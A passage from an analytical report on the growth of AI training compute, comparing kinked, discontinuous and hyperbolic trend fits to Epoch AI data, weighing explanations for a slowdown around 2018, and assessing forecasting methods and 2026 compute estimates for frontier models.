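| Curve | BIC, with AlphaGo | Later growth per year | BIC, without AlphaGo | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked | −38 | 3.3x | −21 | 4.2x |
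| Discontinuous | −44 | 4.4x | −19 | 4.8x |
| Hyperbola | +37 | – | +39 | – |

Both curves with a break beat the simple exponential in every bootstrap resample, with or without the AlphaGo models. The evidence for a break is much stronger here than in the series of all notable models, where the simple exponential scored best. Growth slowed in each case. The simple exponential fitted to the whole period from 2010 to May 2024 rises by 5.3x a year.

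The choice between the two broken curves depends on whether the AlphaGo models are included. The discontinuous curve has the lowest BIC with them, and the kinked curve has the lowest without them. (In the main text, Epoch AI describes the kinked curve as the best fit with AlphaGo included, but the scores in its appendix and one of its footnotes favour the discontinuous one.) The AlphaGo models add two very high points in 2017, which are best fitted by a steep rise followed by a drop and a new start from a lower level. Without those points there is no drop to fit, so a change in slope without a jump is enough.

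Epoch AI preferred to leave the two models out, arguing that they were atypical of modern machine learning because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. That is a reasonable view of what the trend should measure, but the simulations did use the compute, and an analyst interested in the largest training runs of any kind could also include them. The choice changes the growth rate after the kink from 4.2x a year to 3.3x, and the 90% intervals (3.6x to 4.9x and 2.8x to 4.1x) overlap only slightly.

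Much of the evidence for any break also comes from the AlphaGo models. Removing them cuts the kinked curve's BIC advantage from 38 points to 21. In ten-fold cross-validation, the kink reduces the average squared error from 0.74 to 0.63 with the AlphaGo models, but only from 0.53 to 0.51 without them. Without them, the discontinuous curve has an error of 0.54, slightly worse than the straight line's 0.53.

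Including the AlphaGo models also changes the uncertainty about the break's date. Both kinked fits, with and without these models, put the break in January 2018. With them, the 90% interval runs from December 2016 to January 2018, so the best estimate is at the very end of it, three months after AlphaGo Zero. Without them, the interval is nearly three years long, from October 2016 to August 2019. For the discontinuous curve, it is almost six years long, from September 2014 to June 2020.

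The hyperbola's one extra parameter should worsen its score by about five points at most in a series of this size. A deficit of 37 or 39 points means that the fitted hyperbola bent upwards when a nearly straight one would have matched the data much better. The size of the deficit therefore reflects the fitting procedure more than the evidence. The poor score is still some evidence against acceleration, because an upward bend would have improved the fit if the frontier had been accelerating.

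The slowdown doesn't come from choosing the running top ten models. When Epoch AI varied the cut-off from 5 to 20, the discontinuous curve beat the simple exponential in every resample at each cut-off, by 38 to 53 points. This check seems to have included the AlphaGo models, since its growth rate for the top ten matches that of the fit that included them.

Epoch AI looked at the top models from Google and DeepMind and again found the best break in January 2018, whether the fitted curve had a kink or a jump. However, the growth rate after the break depends on the curve. It is 3.5x a year with a kink and 5.2x with a jump, compared with 4.9x for a straight line through the whole series. BIC strongly favours both broken curves over the straight line, but cross-validation favours neither, so Epoch AI kept the straight line.

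### Language models and the wider field

Compute growth slowed later for the top ten language models. Epoch AI fitted data on these models from June 2017 to May 2024 and dated the break to June 2020 (90% interval April 2019 to December 2021), soon after the release of GPT-3. After the break, compute grew 5.0x a year, about half the 10x a year that a single exponential gives for the whole period. The curve with a break beat the single exponential by 15 points and in 98% of resamples.

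A curve with a jump at the same date scores about half a point better still and gives later growth of 6.7x. That margin is too small to choose between the two. Epoch AI reports the 5.0x figure but adds that growth of up to 7x would also fit the evidence.

This break seems to have occurred because language models caught up with the rest of the field and then could grow only as fast as the largest runs of any kind. In Epoch AI's current list, only one of the ten largest notable models released from 2010 to the end of 2017 was a language model, Google's translation system GNMT. The other nine played games or processed images. By the end of 2020, seven of the ten largest were language models.

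The same change complicates the 2018 break in the overall top ten. That series consists mostly of game-playing and vision systems before the break and increasingly of language models after it. The break could mean that developers everywhere began scaling up more slowly, or that one kind of system had peaked while another was still catching up. A single growth rate for "the frontier" hides this change in membership, and fitting a different curve would not reveal it.

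The data for all notable language models, large and small, show no sign of a break. A simple exponential of 9.5x a year scores more than ten points better than either broken curve, and the kinked curve scores best in only 23% of resamples.

For notable models of every kind, the simple exponential also has the best score, though less decisively. Epoch AI found that the kinked curve was better in 42% of resamples and the discontinuous one in 46%, though bootstrap samples tend to favour flexible curves. The best date for a kink is December 2018, but the 90% interval runs from November 2013 to October 2023. The data run from 2010 to May 2024, so the interval covers most of the years in which the procedure could place a break.

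After that kink, in December 2018, the training compute of notable models grew 5.6x a year, compared with 4.1x for a straight line through the whole series. Growth for the typical notable model therefore sped up in the same year that growth at the frontier slowed down. The speed-up may be noise, but anyone who reads the 2018 slowdown as the start of a new era for AI training compute still has to explain why the wider field shows no slowdown.

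The next table collects the results. Intervals are 95% for the large-scale models and 90% for the rest.

| Series | Preferred curve | Break | Growth per year after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale models | Separate trend, picked out by eye | September 2015 | 2.3x (1.6x to 2.9x) |
| Near-record models | Kinked | About 2017 | Not given |
| Top ten, with AlphaGo | Discontinuous | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |
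| Top ten, without AlphaGo | Kinked | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Top ten language models | Discontinuous, by half a point | June 2020 (January 2019 to February 2022) | 6.7x (3.5x to 9.3x) |
| The same | Kinked, nearly tied | June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) |
| All notable language models | Simple exponential | None | 9.5x throughout (7.4x to 12.2x) |
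| All notable models | Simple exponential | None | 4.1x throughout (3.7x to 4.6x) |

### Newer data and a revised estimate

The 2024 comparison uses data up to May 2024, before Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 were released. Epoch AI's later fits, including one to 428 notable models up to September 2025, each use a single growth rate and don't test for a break. Another of these fits, on the November 2026 dashboard, gives 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, which is narrower than the 2024 interval. The 5x rate agrees with the kinked fit for top language models, but less well with the 6.7x from the discontinuous curve.

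The list of 428 models also allows a rough check on the top ten. The table below shows the annual growth in the average compute of the ten largest models released between 2010 and each date, with the average taken on a logarithmic scale. This differs slightly from Epoch AI's method, which fits a line through every model that entered the top ten.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| End of 2012 to end of 2014 | 6.8x |
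| End of 2014 to end of 2017 | 5.4x |
| End of 2017 to end of 2020 | 4.0x |
| End of 2020 to end of 2023 | 5.2x |
| End of 2023 to September 2025 | 3.8x |

Training compute grew 5.9x a year before 2018 and 4.4x a year afterward. But growth had already slowed before 2018, and it picked up again after 2020. The estimate for recent growth is probably too low, because several leading developers stopped publishing enough information for anyone to estimate their compute. Each estimate is based on so few models that the pattern could come from one slowdown around 2018, a gradual decline in the growth rate since 2012, or a decline with some random variation.

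Epoch AI's list also has new estimates for the two AlphaGo outliers, 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master. The AlphaGo Zero estimate is about 200 times lower than OpenAI's. Both programs now rank below GNMT, which came out a year earlier, and AlphaGo Zero would fall just short of Lohn's 10% cut-off. The list gives no reason for the change, but the new figures may leave out the simulated games, which used most of the compute.

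If the lower figures are right, compute grew about 1,400-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, not 300,000-fold, and doubled every 5.8 months. Sevilla and colleagues found almost exactly that rate for 2012 to 2022, so little of the 3.4-month trend would be left to explain. The $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the most striking evidence of a departure in funding, would probably also be far too high.

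The 2018 slowdown would shrink but not disappear. In the rough check above, which uses the new estimates, growth in the top ten falls from 5.9x to 4.4x a year at the end of 2017. Restoring OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero alone makes the fall steeper, from 6.6x to 4.1x. That one change accounts for more than a third of the steeper fall on a log scale. If the simulated games do account for the difference between the two AlphaGo Zero estimates, the size of the break depends on whether generating training data counts as training, a matter of definition that statistical tests can't settle.

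### A slower frontier and the case for acceleration

Frontier compute grew more slowly after 2018 than before in all four fits that put a break in the top-ten series, and in the newer data. A growth rate that had risen steadily since 2010 would have produced the opposite, so this is evidence against continuing acceleration at the frontier, whichever break date or broken curve is used. The main reservation is that growth in a running top ten can slow just because more models compete for a place, and nobody has measured how much of the slowdown this explains.

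The slowdown is small next to the change around 2010. Even the lowest estimate of growth after 2018, 3.3x a year (0.52 OOM), is about three times the rate before 2010 when measured in OOMs a year. A supporter of smooth acceleration could therefore treat the slower years as a temporary dip in a curve that still bends upwards over seventy years. But growth would then have to speed up again, and the dashboard's 5x a year for top language models is no faster than the 5.3x a year that a single line gives for the top ten from 2010 to 2024.

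The evidence of a slowdown doesn't show that a new era began in 2018. In Epoch AI's comparison, only the two curves with an abrupt break could slow down, because the one smooth alternative, the hyperbola, can only speed up. A quadratic with a negative squared term would let growth decline a little each year, and it has one parameter fewer than a kink. Epoch AI could easily add it to the comparison. If it scored as well as the kink, there would be no reason to single out 2018, and the frontier's history since 2010 would be a smooth curve that bends downwards.

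## What drives the growth rate and whether its causes change abruptly

A curve fitted to training compute can show that growth changed around 2010 or 2018, but not why. To look for causes, analysts split training compute into the quantities that developers control:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Training compute is the product of factors such as the number of chips and their speed, so the growth rates of these factors add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. For example, if a developer doubles its number of chips every year (0.30 OOM) and the chips get 1.4x faster (0.15 OOM), its compute grows by 0.45 OOM a year, or 2.8x.

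Because the factors multiply, steady growth in each gives steady growth in total training compute. A one-time jump in one factor, such as a switch to faster hardware, raises the level of compute but leaves the later growth rate unchanged. A lasting change in the growth rate requires at least one factor to keep growing at a new rate.

### The breakdown since 2018

Epoch AI estimated the growth of three of these factors using 63 models released in 2018 or later that were in the top ten at the time.

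| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6x a year, a little less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The gap arises because developers disclose different details for different models. Among models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3x a year. Epoch AI left out utilisation, whose slight rise would account for about 7% of the growth.

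A different dataset gives similar results for the hardware. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5x a year, with 1.6x from more chips and 1.6x from faster ones. Training compute grew faster than that, mostly because training runs became longer.

Of the factors behind compute growth, chip speed most obviously rises in steps. Nvidia's A100 was 2.5 times as fast as the V100, and the H100 was about three times as fast as the A100. Epoch AI therefore also fitted chip speed as a series of flat steps, and found that average growth from start to end didn't differ significantly from the slope of a straight line (p = 0.79). This supports the 1.41x figure, but it doesn't test whether steps or a straight line describe chip speed better.

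The steps would be hard to see in training compute anyway. If compute rose by half an order of magnitude at a time, it would never be more than a factor of 1.8 from a trend line through the middle of the steps, which is less than the error in many compute estimates. Developers also adopt new chips at different times, which blurs the steps. A cause can therefore change abruptly without producing a visible break in the trend.

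### Spending and the change around 2010

Papers from before 2010 often omit the hardware details this breakdown needs. Training compute can be expressed more coarsely as the money spent on a run multiplied by the compute each dollar buys.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) applies this split to 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Spending on the final training run grew by about 0.5 OOM a year, or threefold, while GPU computing power per dollar grew by 0.12 OOM a year. Spending therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in compute.

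Before 2010, spending per training run can hardly have grown, because computing per dollar improved at least as fast as training compute grew. After decades of being roughly flat, spending per run then began to triple every year. This abrupt change in a cause of growth is better evidence for distinct eras than the growth rates of compute alone.

The spending data in the 2023 study doesn't show that the change was abrupt. The study calculates spending by dividing compute by a smooth price trend, so any change in the compute trend, gradual or abrupt, reappears in the spending data. The study also starts in 2009, so it has no earlier spending trend for comparison and doesn't show whether spending took off in one year or over ten.

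The low starting point of the study's trend line may explain why growth could speed up so much. The line begins at two cents per training run in 2009, assuming every system ran on GPUs. Two cents buys about 40 minutes on a $500 graphics card that lasts two years. A researcher could have used a thousand times as much compute by leaving one such card running for a month, so money can't have been the constraint on a typical project.

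Adopting GPUs would by itself have produced a one-time increase in compute, perhaps spread over a few years. To keep compute growing at the new rate, developers had to keep adding chips. According to OpenAI, large projects went from using a handful of GPUs to as many as 100 by 2016, and each GPU also became about five times as fast.

In 2018 OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. In its 2019 addendum it said the slower early trend was probably due to a combination of how much compute researchers could use and how much they were willing to spend. Both could have changed gradually as results improved.

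### Feedback from results to money

Smooth acceleration requires a cause that strengthens as compute grows. The obvious candidate is a loop in which more compute gives better results, which attract money to buy more compute.

Such a loop doesn't necessarily make growth accelerate. If every doubling of compute also doubles the money available for the next increase, compute grows exponentially at a constant rate. This case corresponds to B = 0 in Roodman's growth equation. For growth to accelerate, each doubling has to more than double the money, or something else has to make the loop run faster.

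Recent revenue looks like the stronger kind of loop. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it had reached $105 billion. Revenue growth accelerated over the three periods, from 3.1x a year to 4.7x and then 7.5x.

Compute has grown more steadily. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity roughly tripled each year, and computing power grew about 4x a year because chips also got faster. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget.

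Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending grows 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic's growth is faster partly because it started well behind and has been catching up.

A longer series for OpenAI supports the same conclusion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines the company's tax filings with Epoch AI's estimates to reconstruct the compute used for training and experiments. That compute appears to have grown at a constant exponential rate. This evidence is useful because it includes experiments, which training compute figures omit, but it covers only one company.

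One reason compute hasn't accelerated along with revenue may be that developers buy it before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the largest labs' current profits. Outside investors pay in advance because they expect growth. When revenue arrives, it can replace some of their funding instead of adding to it.

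AI revenue was still small for most of the period since 2010, so the feedback loop between better results and more compute must have depended on spending by investors and parent companies. Nobody has measured how strongly better results raised that spending. The feedback has been real in recent years, but there is still no evidence that it makes training compute accelerate.

### Explanations for the slowdown around 2018

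Frontier growth slowed around 2018, and Epoch AI suggested that developers had used up the computing power that was readily available. In the early 2010s, experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. Once researchers saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on small but fast-growing groups of GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to acquire.

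The two-cent training runs of 2009 and the scale of the threshold both fit this account. A run of 10²² FLOP would have taken a month on about 1,300 of the faster GPUs that OpenAI describes for 2014 to 2016, at 10 trillion operations a second each and 30% utilisation. Large projects at the time used at most about 100.

The timing fits less well. Google's translation system GNMT had already come close to 10²² FLOP in 2016, at about 7 × 10²¹ by OpenAI's rough estimate. Apart from the AlphaGo programs, the next notable model clearly above the threshold was Megatron-BERT in September 2019. This three-year pause is consistent with 10²² FLOP being hard to pass, but the V100 came out during it, in June 2017, and about 100 of them could have done such a run in a month. The new chip should have raised the threshold about tenfold just when the threshold was supposed to start slowing developers down.

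Epoch AI's breakdown of growth into factors can't show whether the causes changed abruptly, because it begins in 2018, after most of the fast growth. When Epoch AI started the analysis in 2017 instead, chip speed grew 1.6x a year rather than 1.4x, which hints at a change. Cottier and colleagues note that chips got a one-time speed gain from moving to less precise number formats, so part of the earlier growth may have come from that switch.

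In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues had offered four explanations for a related observation, the slow growth of their large-scale models between 2016 and 2022:

- **A chip shortage from 2020 to 2022.** GPUs sold for up to three times their list price in Germany and Austria in 2021, and Nvidia struggled to supply its A100.
- **Engineering difficulty.** Developers had to divide large models among many chips and train the parts in parallel, which often took a dedicated team.
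- **Budget limits.** Google's T5 project may have cost $10 million in cloud computing, and OpenAI had received $500 million in computing credits from Microsoft, which might have had to cover many experiments.
- **Undisclosed models.** Companies may have trained larger systems without publishing them.

The shortage came too late to explain a slowdown in 2018. It overlaps with the later slowdown among top language models but explains that poorly too, because the average compute of the ten largest models grew faster from 2020 to 2023 than in the previous three years. Engineering difficulty is a more plausible cause, because a large cluster is useful only if developers can divide the work efficiently. This is close to Epoch AI's own explanation.

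Using a running top ten of models, Cottier and colleagues found that training costs had grown by 0.38 OOM (2.4x) a year since 2016. The 2023 cost study had found that spending on large-scale systems grew by only 0.2 OOM a year, which seemed to give some support to the idea that budgets limit growth. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap between that rate and the study's overall rate to early outliers such as AlphaGo Zero.

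Hardware spending also kept rising. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware costing less than $10 million, while Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million. If budgets limited growth, that limit rose roughly a hundredfold in five years. The last explanation, undisclosed models, would mean that the slowdown was partly an illusion, but such models are hard to check.

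Epoch AI wrote that it didn't have enough information to tell what caused the slowdown and wasn't confident in its explanation. Sevilla and colleagues also presented their explanations only as hypotheses. The most complete explanation so far is that developers ran out of slack. That would slow growth fairly abruptly for any one developer, but gradually for the field if developers reached the limit in different years.

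### The surge in chip sales in 2023

The market for AI chips offers a much clearer case of an abrupt change. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5x a year from 2024 on. There are signs of further slowing since then, but they aren't statistically significant.

The change is sharp even within single quarters. The table totals Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same computing power). Nvidia is the best comparison because Epoch AI's estimates for other chip designers start later.

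| Quarter | Nvidia AI chips sold (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71,000 |
| Q3 2022 | 74,000 |
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 |
| Q1 2023 | 92,000 |
| Q2 2023 | 212,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 343,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 |

The total computing power Nvidia sold was almost flat during 2022, then more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2023. From the end of 2022 to the end of 2023 it grew 5.8x. Higher demand led Nvidia to sell 2.7 times as many chips, and at the same time the H100 replaced the A100, which made the average chip 2.2 times as fast.

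Training compute has not surged as chip sales did. Epoch AI's fitted trend for frontier language models has stayed near 5x a year, while chip sales grew faster than that in 2023 and have grown more slowly since. The two rates can differ temporarily for several reasons.

Training time is the simplest driver. If runs get 1.5x longer and utilisation rises 1.1x each year, training compute can grow 5x a year while the computing power of the clusters grows only 3x. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the largest language models have grown 1.4x longer each year since 2020, which still accounts for a good part of the gap between 5x and 2.5x.

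Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than the year before. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months.

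The same flexibility meant that when chip supply surged in 2023, buyers could use the new chips to serve users, recommend content or rent out computing power, without making any one training run larger.

Delays smooth out a surge in chip sales. Chips may take a quarter or two to go from sale to use, and a developer then needs months to train and release a model. Training runs also use chips bought over several years, and that stock rises less abruptly than quarterly sales. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, before the steepest part of the surge.

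The surge should therefore have affected training compute mainly in models released from 2024 onwards. But a single growth rate fitted to all the years since 2020 can't show this effect, and Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Training compute could have jumped modestly after the surge without the jump being visible in the published estimates.

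## Predicting the next change in growth

A forecaster who thinks in eras assumes the current growth rate will hold until a new era begins. At 5x a year, the record for training compute would rise from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in July 2030. The fitted curve does not show when the growth rate will change, just as the slope before 2010 did not show that it would change that year.

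### Counting past breaks

The history does supply a count of breaks, and a count can be turned into a rough probability. The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose breaks arrive at random, at an average rate that never changes, and that an analyst has seen n of them in T years. The analyst starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption for someone who knows nothing about the rate beforehand. Here it has the effect of adding half a break to the count. The chance of at least one break in the next h years is then

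1 − (T / (T + h))^(n + ½)

| Breaks counted | Years observed | Chance of another within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One since 1952 (2010) | 74 | 9% | 17% |
| All four proposed breaks since 1952 | 74 | 25% | 43% |
| None since 2010 (all notable models) | 16 | 13% | 22% |
| One since 2010 (running top ten, 2018) | 16 | 33% | 52% |
| Three since 2010 (2015, 2018 and 2020) | 16 | 61% | 82% |

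The chance of a break within five years ranges from 9% to 61%, depending entirely on which breaks the analyst counts and over how long. The 61% estimate is the least defensible because it combines three breaks from three different series (large-scale models, the running top ten, and the top ten language models). No single series has had three breaks since 2010, so combining them overstates how often any one series changes. A forecast for the running top ten should count only that series' breaks, which gives a chance of about a third.

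The 9% estimate has problems too. It is based on one break in 74 years, so the 90% range for the underlying rate runs from one break every 19 years to one every 420, which puts the chance of a break in the next five years anywhere from 1% to 23%. A change as small as the one proposed for 2018 would also be undetectable in the 19 models from before 2010, which is partly why the early decades count as years without a break.

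Counting past breaks also doesn't help predict the direction or size of the next one. The growth rate nearly quadrupled around 2010, while the proposed breaks in 2018 and 2020 were slowdowns.

### Hanson's forecast from earlier modes

Robin Hanson used his history of world output to forecast the timing and size of the next change in growth. His series has two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Each new mode of growth was roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before, and output rose by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next took over. If both patterns continue, a new mode could appear within the next century. Roodman reports that its doubling time would be measured in days.

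The method needs regularities across several transitions. Hanson had two transitions to work with, while training compute has had one large acceleration. That is little basis for a prediction, as applying the method anyway shows. Compute rose by about 9.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) between 1952 and 2010, and then its growth rate became 3.8 times as high. If the second era also covered 9.8 OOM, at 0.65 OOM a year, it would have ended around the beginning of 2025. The growth rate would then have become 3.8 times as high again, or about 300x a year, but no such acceleration has happened.

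### Extrapolating the growth rate itself

If growth has accelerated smoothly, the forecaster estimates how quickly the growth rate has been rising and assumes it will keep rising in the same way, without having to predict a break.

Roodman's model of world output is the most careful forecast of this type. It starts from the equation for a hyperbola, in which a larger economy grows faster, and adds random shocks at every moment. Because growth depends on the size of the economy, shocks have lasting effects. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and might delay an invention by centuries. The model therefore describes a range of possible histories. When Roodman fitted it to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE, most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions.

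Starting from its 2019 level, output in the model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹. This near-certainty comes from the equation, and Roodman doesn't take it literally. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. The conventional forecast he was testing is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

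An older forecast of the same kind has already failed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's population curve became infinite on a day in November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth had slowed to about 1% a year well before it.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, doubts that past economic growth was hyperbolic. Much of the early data is guesswork, and some of the people who made the guesses had a model of population growth in mind. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for the year 1 could explain why growth looks faster between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before. Archaeologists' radiocarbon dates also suggest that some regions had separate bursts of rapid growth after they took up farming. Garfinkel finds it more natural to think of a few distinct transitions, partly because economic historians usually describe growth that way.

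Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that the data for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but added none for breaks, and that acceleration was the better starting assumption because it needs fewer parameters. The figures after 1500, the only ones Garfinkel considers reliable, show growth speeding up steadily and fit three exponentials badly. The supposed turning points in the regional bursts fall at different dates in different series. A smooth process with random shocks would look the same, because two lines with a freely chosen join can fit almost any noisy curve.

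Roodman's own model partly supports Garfinkel. When fitted only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was, so the outcome was mildly surprising. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. But he points out that Garfinkel mostly argues against one strong version of the hypothesis, in which doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. The weaker feedback that Roodman estimates also leads to infinite output.

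### What carries over to training compute

Christiano's point about turning points applies directly. The proposed breaks after 2010 also fall at different dates in different series, as one would expect if at least some of them were noise.

His argument from the reliable data favours acceleration in world output, but it counts against acceleration in training compute. Economic growth accelerated during the centuries that are well measured. Training compute is well measured only since 2010, and the frontier has grown at a steady or slightly falling rate throughout that period.

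Garfinkel's criticism of early data matters less for training compute. An error of 1.5x can hide a trend in ancient population because the population changed so little. Early training compute rose by almost ten orders of magnitude, so the weakness of its record is the small number of models rather than the size of the errors.

The economic theory behind Roodman's scale effect doesn't apply to training compute. In that theory, growth speeds up because more people have more ideas, everyone can share those ideas, and a richer world can support more people. Developers have to buy the compute for each training run, so any feedback from one run to the next has to pass through their revenue and their investors.

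Extrapolating compute growth directly shows how sensitive this kind of forecast is. The growth rate fitted to notable models since 2010 was 3.2x a year with data to mid-2020 and 4.7x with data to September 2025. If growth accelerated steadily and the models are spread evenly over time, a straight-line fit gives the growth rate around the middle of its period, which would be about 2015 for the first figure and 2018 for the second. Continuing that rise gives a growth rate of about 17x a year now, or about 10x after allowing for the larger number of recent models.

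Neither figure is believable. The largest language models are growing 5x a year, and if typical models grew 10x a year for long, they would overtake the largest ones. A forecaster who took the rise from 3.2x to 4.7x at face value would have predicted a large acceleration from what may be mostly a change in which models count as notable.

### How past extrapolations turned out

OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, stopped holding almost immediately. Alex Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) compared it with the largest experiments he could find. The compute used in the largest runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, then less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend in 2021 would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

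Models of that size arrived in 2023. Compared with GPT-3, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute and Google's Gemini Ultra used about 170 times as much. When GPT-4 came out, the 3.4-month trend was about 160 times too high.

Extrapolating the stall in Lyzhov's data instead would have produced a forecast that was far too low. At less than one doubling in three years, the largest training run by March 2023 would have used at most 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but GPT-4 used about 35 times that. AlphaGo Zero had distorted both the fast trend and the stall.

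At the end of 2023, Lohn expected growth in training compute to keep slowing among the largest models, based on both the trend so far and diminishing returns. By his calculation, raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programming problems a model solved from about 65% to 75%, and a trillion dollars would raise it only to about 90%. He thought companies were already becoming reluctant to spend more, and that nobody was likely to train a model large enough to resume the trend of the 2010s.

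He was right about the trend of the 2010s, which has not come back, but wrong about reluctance. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used about 24 times as much compute, a growth rate of 3.9x a year. He also took the lengthening gaps between GPT models as a sign of slowing. If those gaps had kept doubling, GPT-5 would have come out in late 2028. OpenAI released it in August 2025, though with less training compute than GPT-4.5.

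A plain exponential with a moderate growth rate has predicted training compute most accurately. In its 2024 update, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and calculated how large the biggest models would have become if they had grown 4x or 5x a year. The first two rows of the table show its results, and the other two show the same calculation for later models.

| Model | Released | Projected at 4x (FLOP) | Projected at 5x (FLOP) | Estimated (FLOP) |
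|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²⁷ | Roughly 0.6 to 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

The first two rows are a weak test because Epoch AI derived its 4x to 5x estimate from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came out more than a year after the data ended, and it still fell within the range. Epoch AI had written that the rate was likely to hold in the near future unless new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs appeared.

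### The 2026 estimates

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a rough estimate based on the hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The GPUs were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which can each do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of them would do 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and 1.1 × 10²⁷ in 165 days, the range of run lengths that Epoch AI considered for GPT-4.5. The chips are twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, so the total could be around 2 × 10²⁷.

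吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that OpenAI pretrained its new model at its Stargate data centre in Texas, in the company's largest training project so far. This confirms a forecast Epoch AI made after GPT-5, that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI reasoned that once OpenAI learned to scale up post-training productively, it would have a reason to train larger models again. Extrapolating from GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have predicted a decrease in training compute.

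But Astra probably falls short of the 4x projection. Its estimated 0.6 to 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP implies growth of 3.4x to 3.7x a year since GPT-3. Transformer said GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on the pattern of earlier GPT models, and OpenAI reached about that much only in September 2026, a year after GPT-5. If no other developer has used more training compute, the record has at most about doubled since Grok 4. Growth of 5x a year would have raised it more than sixfold over the same period.

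This could be the beginning of a slowdown, or another developer may have a larger model with no published compute estimate. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed growth of 5x a year in November 2026, but one slow year would barely change a rate fitted to all the data since 2020. The next OpenAI run should be more informative. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. Running four times as many of the same chips for as long would provide four times Astra's compute. That would be growth of 4x a year if the model arrives in September 2027, or 2.5x a year if it arrives six months later.

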